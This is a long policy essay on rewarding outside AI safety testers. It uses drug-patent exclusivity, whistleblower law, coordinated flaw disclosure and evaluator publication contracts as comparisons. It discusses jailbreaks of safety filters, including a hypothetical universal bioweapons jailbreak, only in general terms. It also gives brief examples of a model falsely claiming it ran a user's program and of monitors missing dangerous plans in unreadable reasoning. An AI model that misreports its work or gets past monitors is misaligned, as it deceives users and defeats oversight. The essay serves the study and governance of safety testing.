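Before the act, a company that wanted to copy a drug introduced after 1962 had to apply as if it had just invented the drug, which meant running its own clinical trials. More than 100 such drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even after their patents had expired, according to Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*. The act lets a generic maker rely on the original trials if its copy has the same active ingredient and the body absorbs it in the same way. It also sets out a procedure for disputes over patents that have not yet expired, which Jeung (2025), in *Antitrust and the Orange Book*, describes in detail:

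1. The maker of a new drug tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which patents cover it. The FDA lists them in a publication known as the Orange Book, without checking whether they are valid or even relevant.
2. A generic maker that wants to sell its copy before a listed patent expires certifies that the patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. This is a Paragraph IV certification. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the earliest date is four years after the drug's approval. The generic maker must also send the patent owner a detailed statement of its factual and legal grounds.
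3. The patent owner has 45 days to sue. The law treats the application itself as a technical infringement, so a court can hear the dispute before anyone has sold a single pill.
4. If the owner sues in time, the FDA cannot approve the copy for up to 30 months, unless the generic maker wins sooner. If the case is still running after that, the generic maker can start selling, but it risks having to pay damages.
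5. The first company to file a substantially complete application with a Paragraph IV certification can get 180 days as the only independent generic maker on the market. The period begins when it starts selling.

Without the 180-day exclusive right, a generic maker could spend millions of dollars defeating a patent, only for competitors to enter the market and drive down the price. AI testers have the same problem, since most of the benefit of their work goes to other people. Hemphill and Sampat put the value of the 180 days at hundreds of millions of dollars for a best-selling drug. Drug buyers pay for that exclusivity, because a single generic maker can charge more than several competing ones would.

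The right goes to the first company to file, not the first to win in court, and companies that file on the same day share it. A company that persuades the Patent Office's appeal board to cancel a patent earns no exclusivity, even though that route is cheaper. The original manufacturer can also reduce the challenger's reward by launching a generic version of its own drug. In a case published by Justia, Mylan had just begun selling a generic version of the drug Macrobid when a company licensed by Procter & Gamble launched another. The court held that the FDA had no power to stop the second product.

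A first filer can lose the right in six ways, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. It can fail to market the drug in time, withdraw its application, change its certification, fail to get tentative approval from the FDA in time, or make certain agreements with the manufacturer, the patent owner or another applicant. It also loses the right if all the patents expire.

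### What the exclusive right achieved

In the reward's first 14 years, from 1984 to 1998, the FDA gave exclusivity only to companies that had won in court, and just three applicants qualified. After a court rejected this policy, the FDA extended exclusivity to first filers who settled their case or whom the patent owner never sued. *Pharmaceutical Patent Challenges* (Grabowski, Brain and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 60 applications earned it in the next five years. Part of this increase was automatic, because some challenges that qualified under the new rule would not have qualified under the old one.

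The rate of challenges is better evidence. Grabowski and colleagues studied 214 drugs approved between 1994 and 2006. Generic makers challenged at least one patent on 54% of the drugs approved around 1995 and on 79% of those approved around 2003. For drugs with annual sales above $1 billion, the median time from approval to a challenge also fell, from about seven years to exactly four, the earliest the law allows.

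For comparison, Grabowski and colleagues looked at 24 biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells), whose challengers could not earn exclusivity. Only seven faced patent litigation. This supports the view that exclusivity encourages challenges, but biologics are also harder to copy, and pharmacists could not simply substitute one version for another. Either difference would also have reduced challenges.

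In *Patent challenge and generic entry*, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tried to isolate the effect of exclusivity by fitting a model of generic makers' decisions to American data from 2003 to 2022. In their simulation, 10.27% of generic applications would include a patent challenge without exclusivity, compared with 14.37% under the current 180 days. These rates are much lower than those of Grabowski and colleagues because they are percentages of applications, and one drug can attract many.

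Longer periods added little overall. They had more effect on drugs that nobody had challenged, where a two-year period produced a challenge rate of 15.38%. Each extension attracts more challengers, who compete away part of the extra profit, just as a larger bounty attracts more entrants. Drug buyers gained when the period went from nothing to 180 days, but their gains shrank at two years because they paid high prices for longer. In the same simulation, cutting generic makers' fixed costs by 10% raised the overall challenge rate to 15.06%. The working paper leaves out payments from manufacturers to challengers. It also assumes that companies don't choose when to file, so it provides no evidence about how exclusivity affects races to file.

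As challenges increased, manufacturers obtained more patents per drug. Hemphill and Sampat found that the median rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–1987 to seven for those approved in 2012–2014. The asthma drug Singulair had a single patent, and a generic version was approved the day that patent expired, after about 14 years. The lung drug Esbriet had 20 patents that could have protected it for nearly 19 years, but a generic version reached the market after eight.

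Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (2026), use these two drugs to illustrate a general pattern. Across drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, growth in challenges offset growth in patents, so the average time a drug spent without generic competition hardly changed. They estimate that the two sides together spend $2 billion to $4 billion a year on the lawsuits. They also find that owners let nearly half of all listed patents lapse early rather than pay fees that total at most $14,470 over a patent's life, which suggests that many of these patents were worth little even to their owners.

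The challenges may still have brought generic versions to market sooner. For drugs that first faced a generic between 2000 and 2023, Hemphill and Sampat calculate that the patents would have lasted 17.5 years on average, but the FDA approved a generic after 13.0 years. If manufacturers would have filed the same patents anyway, challenges and settlements brought generics forward by about four and a half years. The benefit may be smaller, because manufacturers may have filed some patents only to defend against challengers. Durvasula and Ouellette take no position on which trend caused the other.

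Challengers also did best against the weaker patents. In cases that reached a final judgment, brand-name manufacturers won 92% of the time on patents for the active ingredient but only 32% of the time on secondary patents, such as those for a coating or a new dosage. This pattern suggests that much of the litigation removed patents that the Patent Office should not have granted. Some critics still accuse generic makers of "prospecting", or challenging everything in the hope that a few cases pay off.

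The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic makers, opposes any change to the 180-day exclusivity period. It argues that a challenger may have to defeat 72 patents at an estimated $10 million per suit, while the brand-name manufacturer can obtain each patent for about $25,000 and needs only one to be upheld. It also says that generics launched with exclusivity saved the American health system nearly $20 billion in 2020.

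The argument about costs is persuasive and consistent with Zhang and Zhao's estimate that an average challenge costs slightly more ($6.04 million) than the 180 days of exclusivity are worth ($5.7 million). The $20 billion is weaker evidence, because it includes savings from generics that would have arrived without exclusivity. In Zhang and Zhao's model, removing exclusivity would cut the challenge rate by less than a third, although the association calls it the only incentive to challenge patents. Buyers also give up larger savings during the exclusivity period. The association cites FDA data that a first generic reduces costs by 39%, while six or more generics often reduce prices by over 95%.

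### Suing on the government's behalf

The US False Claims Act gives the first challenger a share of the money a company has to repay. It covers companies that knowingly cheat the federal government, for instance by charging for goods that do not meet the contract. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue in the government's name. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

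Under the False Claims Act, a company that loses a suit owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The person who sued receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government took over the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't. While the suit is pending, only the government may bring a related suit based on the same facts. The act also blocks most suits that merely repeat public information, unless the person suing was an original source of that information.

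The False Claims Act can already reward someone who exposes a false claim about security. In July 2025, the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming to meet cybersecurity standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. A former Illumina director who had filed the suit received $1.9 million. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

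An AI developer that lied about a safeguard to win a federal contract could face a similar suit. The act would not cover honest mistakes, or false statements in a system card that were unrelated to government money. A jailbreak can prove that a safeguard fails but not that the developer knew, so the act is more useful to employees than to outside testers.

Because of the secrecy and the ban on related suits, a second person may unknowingly spend months preparing a case that someone else has already filed. Appeal courts have also disagreed about whether a first complaint too vague to succeed can still block a better one. The Supreme Court eased these problems in 2015 by ruling that the first suit blocks others only while it is pending.

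### What an AI tester could receive

The proposals for AI bounties and evaluators in earlier sections offer money, access or public credit, but none would give the first challenger an exclusive right. The two American laws are therefore only an analogy for AI, and the analogy has a large gap. A generic maker that defeats a patent can sell the drug, but a tester who refutes a safety claim has nothing new to sell, so someone has to create a reward.

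AI developers would also respond differently from drug companies. A drug company keeps filing patents despite challenges because each patent may delay competition. An AI developer gains less from a precise safety claim, and if refuting it gave challengers a valuable right, the developer could stop making precise claims. An exclusive right would therefore work only if the law required testable claims or, as proposed above, the scheme counted vague claims against the developer.

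**A share of a penalty** comes closest to the False Claims Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest ones. The law does not give informants a share. If it gave 20% to the first person to report a violation, the reward could reach $200,000, four times OpenAI's current biology bounty.

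Even that would be too little for the small team in the first section unless the developer gave it better tools. SB 53 also exempts statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so a tester could refute a claim completely and still receive nothing. An employee with an email showing that managers knew the claim was false would have a much better chance.

Giving an informant part of a fine costs the public little if no one would otherwise have reported the violation. Delay is a more serious risk, because an informant gains by waiting if penalties grow with each day or each customer. Rewarding only the first report helps, since anyone who waits may lose the whole reward to someone else. The law could also base the share on the violations that had occurred when the informant first learned of them, so that waiting would never increase it.

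**A publication window.** A panel could give the first challenger the sole right to publish a verified finding for, say, 30 days. Researchers compete to publish first, so this would appeal to those who care more about recognition than money, and it would cost the sponsor almost nothing. However, it would prevent anyone who found the same flaw independently from publishing it during that time, and a friend of the developer could file first and then publish nothing.

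The exclusivity window would also be hard to enforce. Participants in a bounty can agree to wait, but that agreement wouldn't bind testers who never joined. It would be better to give the first challenger exclusive credit than exclusive control of the information. A public record could name the challenger and the filing date, while everyone else remained free to warn users under the normal disclosure rules. The challenger would still get most of the reputational benefit.

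The first successful challenger could be given the contract to check the developer's repair. Somebody has to do this check, and the person who found the flaw is well qualified. But the contract is a weak motive for the original test. Suppose it pays $30,000 and the retest costs $20,000. A tester with a 10% chance of finding the flaw gains only $1,000 in expectation (0.1 × $10,000). The contract mainly benefits the public, which gets an early check by someone who wants to know whether the repair works.

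The evaluators' fund described earlier should pay a fixed fee for the retest, because a challenger paid for each failed repair might never approve one. The contract should also be narrow, because a challenger who got past a filter by switching languages will probably try more languages. A second team should look for other ways past the filter.

The option closest to Hatch-Waxman would give a rival developer a market advantage, such as being the only other company allowed to bid for the challenged developer's government contracts for six months. If those contracts brought in $500 million a month and the rival won 5% of that business, it would collect $150 million over the six months.

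Drug buyers benefit from a successful patent challenge because they get a cheaper version of the same drug, but AI customers would get fewer suppliers, and the challenger's model might have the same flaw. An exclusive right would also shut out other developers that had done nothing wrong. Two leading companies could quietly agree never to challenge each other. A regulator may have good reason to suspend an unsafe model, but it should not reserve the lost business for the company that reported the flaw.

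A share of the penalty is a suitable reward for exposing deliberate deception, while public credit and a limited retest contract suit ordinary technical findings. None of these rewards would replace bounties, because an outside tester who refutes a claim made in good faith would still need to be paid.

### Races and duplicated work

Any right that depends on filing first makes people hurry. Drug companies that challenge patents must at least submit a substantially complete application and explain why each patent shouldn't block their product. If an AI scheme accepted a one-line notice that a model "can be jailbroken", testers would file one as soon as a model was released and look for evidence afterwards.

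Weak challenges can be profitable even when nearly all of them fail. Suppose a team can produce one for $500, each has a 2% chance of success, and a success is worth $50,000. Fifty challenges cost the team $25,000 and produce one success on average. If the judge spends $2,000 checking each challenge, checking all fifty costs the scheme $100,000.

To prevent this, the scheme should give a filing date only to a challenge complete enough for a judge to reproduce, and should grant the right only after the judge has verified it. It could also limit each team to five open challenges, so that teams would have to choose their best ones. Testers with a sound but incomplete finding would sometimes lose out to a faster team. That is acceptable, provided they can still warn the developer of an urgent danger without losing their place.

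Many generic makers file on the first permitted day, and Hatch-Waxman makes them share the exclusivity. An AI scheme could likewise treat all complete challenges filed within two weeks of a model's release as simultaneous, and divide the reward among those that a judge verifies. A team could then spend ten days checking its result without losing the whole reward to a team that filed on the second day. The developer would still receive each report immediately.

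Sharing would not remove duplicated work. A generic maker that files second can still sell its copy after the 180 days, but an AI tester who comes second has nothing to sell. The smaller payment for independent duplicates, proposed above for bounties, would cover some of that tester's costs. A public register could also show that somebody had challenged a particular claim, without describing the method. Attackers would learn from it that a weakness might exist, so only approved testers should see the register for claims about biological weapons.

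### Rights that nobody uses

The 180 days begin only when the first filer starts selling. Until then, the FDA generally can't give final approval to later generic makers that have challenged the same patents, so a first filer that doesn't launch can delay them. The industry calls this "parking". Some first filers are waiting for a court ruling or struggling to manufacture the drug, while others have agreed to a later launch date, sometimes in return for money from the brand-name manufacturer (a reverse payment).

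The gut drug rifaximin shows how long this can last. Actavis filed the first application for a generic version in December 2015, according to the case summary site Law.co. Norwich Pharmaceuticals, which applied later, argued that Actavis had lost its exclusivity. In August 2026, more than ten years after the first application, a federal appeals court was still deciding the question.

Norwich lost its argument that Actavis had forfeited its exclusive right by failing to market the drug. FDA Law Blog's *A Costly 180* explains that no event had yet triggered the marketing deadline for one of the patents Actavis had challenged. Norwich made progress on its other argument, that Actavis had forfeited the right by getting tentative approval too late. Robertson (2026), in *DC Circuit tightens US FDA test for retaining Hatch-Waxman exclusivity*, reported that the court found the FDA had applied the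 wrong test of what caused the delay. Lawyers told Robertson that the stricter test could lead to more forfeitures.

Two administrations have proposed simpler rules. The Trump administration wanted the 180 days to begin once a second generic was ready for approval (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Gives Directions On Navigating Generic 180-Day Exclusivity Maze*). The Biden administration wanted to let the FDA approve other generics if the first filer delayed its launch (Pink Sheet, *180-Day Exclusivity Changes Pushed In Biden's Budget Proposal*). The FDA's draft legislation (2022) would have deleted two grounds for forfeiture, failure to market and failure to get tentative approval. Those grounds matter much less if a company that has not launched cannot block other generics.

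Generic makers fear that such changes would make the reward too uncertain to justify a lawsuit. In support, the Association for Accessible Medicines quotes a 2021 article in which Victor Van de Wiele, Jonathan Darrow and Aaron Kesselheim wrote that the proposals were unlikely to improve the supply of generics substantially and likely to weaken the incentive to challenge patents.

AI testers would have less reason to object, because they don't need to build a factory before using their right. Publishing a finding or starting a retest takes days or weeks. A scheme could give the first challenger 30 days from verification to accept the retest contract, and offer it to the next qualified team if the challenger doesn't accept. The challenger should also lose the contract if it withdraws the challenge or makes a private deal with the developer to drop it. The 30 days should stop running if the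 developer causes a delay, for instance by withholding the repaired version.

The developer must not be able to cancel the right by withdrawing the claim. The FDA once allowed drug manufacturers to cancel a generic maker's exclusivity in a similar way. If no patent on a drug remained listed, the agency treated the generic maker's application as though it had never contained a challenge, and the first filer got no exclusivity, according to a court decision on FindLaw. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer could not end a challenger's exclusivity by removing its patents from the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Expiration and 180-Day Generic Exclusivity Under the Hatch-Waxman Act* (2010).

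An AI developer could try the same move much faster, by editing a system card or replacing the model the day after a challenge arrives. The scheme should therefore assess each challenge against the wording of the claim and the version of the model on the date of filing. If the challenge succeeds, the tester should receive the credit and any share of a penalty, even if the model is no longer on sale. In that case, a retest would be worth paying for only if the developer's newer model used the same safeguard.

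## Deciding who learns of a finding, and when

Challengers get public credit only once people can read about their findings, but publishing too early can help attackers. The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected parties first and publishes after an agreed period for repairs.

This worked well for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, while another firm, Wiz, found both independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the details came out. The effort took about two months. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI then used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan, in which a project's maintainers decide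 who learns of a flaw first.

Maintainers of free software lose little when a flaw becomes public after it has been fixed. An AI developer may lose customers when a tester refutes its safety claim, so it has more reason to limit who learns of the finding and to delay telling them.

### From report to publication

A tester first has to find out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects a tester from a ban or a lawsuit, but it normally prevents them from getting credit. A dated fingerprint of the report, like the one proposed above for bounties, would let an anonymous tester claim the finding later.

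The developer then acknowledges the report, which gives the tester proof of the filing date. The repair period should start on the day the tester files a complete report. If it started only when the developer acknowledged the report, the developer could postpone publication by not answering.

Next, someone has to reproduce the result. A verified finding does more for a tester's reputation than an allegation, so delays at this step hurt the tester. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the tester accessed it, for instance through the developer's website or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the other details.

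Repair is usually the longest step, and the tester has no published result in the meantime. Suppose that publishing first is worth $10,000 to a tester, and that each month there is a 5% chance that somebody else publishes the same flaw. After a three-month wait the expected value is about $8,600 (0.95³ × $10,000), and after a year it is about $5,400. Different people can find the same flaw independently, as happened with the PHP flaws. Attackers may be searching too, so long secrecy protects the public less than it seems to.

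Other developers' systems may have the same flaw. The survey found little evidence that AI companies pass reports to their competitors, so a tester who wants to warn every affected developer has to fill in several forms that ask for much the same information. Testers aren't paid for the time this takes, though it can earn them a second bounty and show that the flaw is more important than it first appeared.

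The tester wants the published report to include enough detail for other researchers to check the work and build on it. If the report leaves out the method, readers have to take the result on trust, so the report earns less credit unless a judge has verified the result.

### Why AI flaws don't fit the software timetable

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the developer will eventually fix the flaw. A software patch often removes a bug completely, but Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 was only a partial fix. It blocked one technique in over 99% of cases, and a reworded version of that technique might get through more often. If the tester had to wait for a complete fix before disclosing the flaw, the developer could truthfully say for years that it was still working on one.

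When a developer runs an AI model on its own computers, a new filter protects every customer at once, whereas a software patch protects only people who install it. If anyone can download the model, however, people who want the old version can keep it even after the developer releases a safer one.

A single jailbreak can work on models from several companies. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that this makes it riskier to report a flaw before it is fixed. But telling every developer is risky too. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the method, and only three of ten companies have the flaw. Telling all ten creates an 18% chance of a leak (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 6% for telling only those three. It is therefore worth testing which models are affected before sending the details.

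A report of a finding can be dangerous. Exploiting a software flaw often takes some skill even after the flaw is published, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window. The answers the jailbreak produced may also be harmful, so removing the prompt does not always make the report safe to share.

Some findings need no repair period. For example, attackers can't use the fact that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, so delaying disclosure mainly helps the company prepare its response.

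### A standard report and a centre to pass it on

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed adapting software practice to AI. Testers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, gives the times of the tests and explains how to reproduce the result. It would also list the policies the flaw violates and include tags to help the developer set priorities. For harmful answers, Longpre and Appel recommend statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them, which would expose selective reporting.

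The paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including companies that build products on another company's model. A tester would file only one report, and a developer could no longer keep a shared flaw from its competitors by staying silent.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, puts part of this into practice. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Because even possessing such images can be a crime, the system does not accept reports involving them and directs those testers to the proper authorities. Everyone else must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform has seven fields in total, and the form from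 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has 53.

FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The tester can download it and do nothing more, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The system suggests recipients based on the model the tester named.

Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of their reporting form by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers had trouble with ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the team corrected these. The sessions did not test whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to repair them sooner, which the team leaves to future work.

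FLARE-AI also does less than the proposed centre would, because it doesn't store reports centrally. This means attackers cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it, but also that nobody can prove when a developer received a report or enforce a deadline. A centre could keep only the date and fingerprint of each report, so that stealing its records wouldn't reveal the flaws.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

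Independent testers can publish without permission if they accept the legal risk. Embedded evaluators sign contracts, so disputes over what they can publish have been about the wording of those contracts.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", and on 22 September it published its principles for assessors, written by Lama Ahmad. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that the principles would give AI companies time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. Under the principles, a safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should name its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits. Evaluators could hold OpenAI's system cards to this demanding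 definition.

The negotiations seem to have differed from the promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only for reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

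Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but neither company's reply fully contradicts them, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted control over some reports. How much OpenAI conceded depends on what counts as confidential. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts for testing models before release. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing anything, and confidential information included anything they learned by using an unreleased model. Under that definition, a right to redact confidential information would let OpenAI remove almost every finding from a report on such a model. The contract terms were also confidential, so evaluators could not freely explain the restrictions.

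### What the newer contracts allow

Anthropic settled its terms with METR on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some evidence about safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This arrangement comes closer to the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum than any of OpenAI's agreements do.

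NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

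The table compares METR's terms with OpenAI's older contracts and with the agreements that Apollo Research and Transluce made with OpenAI in November 2026.

| Agreement | What the developer can keep out of a report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | Anything it does not approve in writing | Little, since the contract's terms are confidential |
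| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories of information | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access it requested and was refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

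All three recent agreements let evaluators tell readers about the restrictions, which is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. Transluce's agreement has the largest remaining gap. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model, however serious the problems it finds. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls this committee independent and can appeal to it over redactions, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and the published terms don't oblige it to warn anyone outside.

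UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as categories that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports, while NDTV lists the same three as information that METR cannot see at all. The difference matters because METR can tell readers that a redaction hides something important if it has seen what was removed, but can report only a lack of access if it hasn't.

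Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement that Boise State Public Radio carried, that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it hoped to help establish some. That fairly describes the field in November, but the lack of standards also makes a common rule for publication more useful.

### A rule with deadlines

The rule below could apply to any challenge outsiders bring to the scheme. In it, "the panel" means the panel that judges disputed challenges, and "the centre" means a coordination centre like the one proposed in 2025.

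The tester sends a reproducible report to the developer and the centre, and an unredacted copy to a government AI institute. The repair period starts that day. The developer confirms receipt within 3 days and states within 14 days whether it can reproduce the result. If it disagrees or does not answer, the panel decides. The centre decides within 7 days whether the details could help someone do serious harm. If they could not, the tester may publish everything from day 14. If they could, the developer has 90 days for repairs, and the panel may add 30 days once if the developer shows that a repair is under way. The centre tests which other models have the flaw and tells only their developers, who get the same deadline. After verification, but not before day 30, the centre publishes a notice that names the tester, the refuted claim and the model version. If the notice itself would be dangerous,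 the centre waits until every affected developer has made a repair, or until day 90 at the latest. When the repair period ends, the tester publishes without asking permission. The developer may remove only details that could help someone do serious harm, personal or customer data, legally privileged material, and trade secrets that readers do not need to judge the finding. A public note for each removal states the ground and whether the tester agrees. The panel settles disputes within 14 days and reviews removals made to prevent serious harm every six months.

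The 90-day limit comes from software security, where it is common. The 2024 model rules for safe harbours and OpenAI's target for granting permission to publish use the same figure. The other numbers are assumptions, and a scheme should adjust them after its first year if, for instance, honest developers usually need three weeks to reproduce a jailbreak.

The early notice is necessary because a developer may replace a model before the 90 days are over. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after 69 days, so even a flaw reported on the day the model was released would have become public three weeks after its successor came out. With a notice on day 30, customers would have learned of the flaw while Fable 5.1 was still Anthropic's newest model.

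Trade secrecy is the reason for withholding information that developers are most likely to overuse. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a new design might let a model do most of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, and an evaluator might conclude that the company's monitors would miss a dangerous plan. The developer could remove the description of how the design works, but would have to keep the fact that the reasoning is unreadable, because readers need it to judge the conclusion.

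Someone with the full text has to check whether the developer removed only what the rule allows. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. The same method would work for an outsider's report about a developer. A government institute could make the check without worrying about losing future contracts with the company.

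But an intelligence agency with access to the government's copy might want to use the flaw instead of having it repaired. Officials can also act quickly on a report that the developer has not seen in writing, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. The institute should log everyone who opens a report and promise not to use the report against a model before the developer has received the same text. These safeguards depend on the institute's honesty, so the centre should keep its own record of the dates.

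A recent case resembles the part of the rule that covers dangerous findings. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged organisations to switch to newer standards but withheld their methods. This shows that a public warning can be useful without instructions for an attack. The case was easier than most challenges, though, because the companies had found the weaknesses themselves and neither was accused of making a false claim about its own product.

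### Two findings under the rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that Model M never says it has run a user's program when it hasn't. A tester finds that the model made this false statement in 30 of 200 attempts and files a report on 1 March. By 8 March the centre decides that the details would not help attackers. The developer reproduces the result, and the tester publishes the full method on 15 March. Under a flat 90-day rule, users would have waited until 30 May to learn that they should check the model's work.

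If the developer disputed the result, the tester could still publish on 15 March, but would not yet have a verified challenge. The report should mention the dispute. The developer doesn't need to repair the model by then, and can correct its claim in an afternoon.

Suppose another tester files a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons on the same day. The institute receives the full report, and the developer reproduces the jailbreak on day 10. The centre finds that the jailbreak also works on models from two other companies and tells both of them. Model M's developer installs a new filter on day 40, and one of the other companies does so on day 60.

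The third company hasn't finished by day 90 and gets the extra 30 days. On 30 May, the centre publishes a notice that the jailbreak refuted the claims about the first two models, and names the tester. The notice leaves out the third company's model, since including it would show attackers which model to try. On 29 June the extension ends, and the tester publishes a report on all three models, whether or not the third is safe. The report describes how much effort the jailbreak took and how severe the failure was, but the developers remove the prompts and the models' answers. The panel reviews those removals again in six months.

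If anyone could download the third model, the 120 days would accomplish less. Its developer could warn users and release a safer version, but old copies would still be vulnerable. The panel would probably have to keep the method secret until publishing it would no longer help attackers, which might take years.

The rule works well for harmless findings but less well for dangerous ones, because a tester who finds a more dangerous flaw must wait longer to publish and leave out the most interesting part of the work. If full publication would have been worth $10,000 to that tester and the redacted report is worth half as much, the bounty for a dangerous flaw should be at least $5,000 higher to make up the difference. The institute could also give the tester a signed statement confirming the flaw's severity to show to employers, and let the tester present the method to a small group of vetted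 specialists. Any extra payment should depend on the tester following the disclosure rule, not on a promise to stay silent after the period ends.

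## Settlements between developers and challengers, and how to limit them

In a settlement-style agreement, a challenger gets something from the developer in exchange for not publishing or pursuing the challenge. A challenger who will wait 90 days to publish a finding may agree never to publish it if the developer pays enough. If publication would cost the developer more than the challenger would gain from it, some payment for silence would leave both of them better off. If they settle, the public never learns that the safety claim was false.

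### Why silence can pay both sides

In the earlier prize example, a $35,000 prize attracted 13 testers, each with a 10% chance of finding a flaw, so the chance that at least one would succeed was 75%. Suppose an outside sponsor offers the prize, and publication would cost the developer $20 million, mostly in lost customers. By publishing, the first tester to find the flaw could gain $35,000 and a reputation worth perhaps $10,000. If the developer instead paid that tester $1 million to stay silent, both would be better off.

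The other 12 testers may still find the flaw. If they keep working and each has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). The first tester's silence therefore lowers the chance of publication only from 100% to 72%, but that reduction is still worth about $5.6 million to the developer (28% of $20 million), more than 100 times what the tester gives up. The first deal remains tempting, even though other testers make the silence less reliable. The developer may have to pay again, and a later finder who hears about the first deal can ask for more.

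Giving the first finder an exclusive right encourages people to look for flaws but also makes hiding them more profitable. The other challengers have little left to win and may stop looking. One payment is then enough to keep a flaw quiet, and the finder's silence is worth up to the full $20 million.

The 72% figure assumes that one tester's success gives no information about the others' chances. But finding a flaw proves that one exists. In the version of the example with a 50% chance of no flaw, each remaining tester would then have a 20% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 93%. If the first finder is far more skilled than the rest, and each of them has only a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 31%. The developer has seen the method, so it can judge better than anyone else how likely a second discovery is.

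How much the public loses depends on whether the developer then fixes the flaw. A quiet fix makes users safer, but they still trust the tests that missed the flaw. Without a fix, they remain exposed and don't know it. The developer's $20 million also overstates what secrecy saves society, because most of that money would have gone to competitors.

### Reverse payments for drug patents

Drug companies have made deals of this kind under the Hatch-Waxman Act, which gives the first challenger 180 days of exclusivity. They are called reverse payments because the patent owner pays the challenger to stop, whereas in an ordinary patent settlement the company accused of infringement pays the owner.

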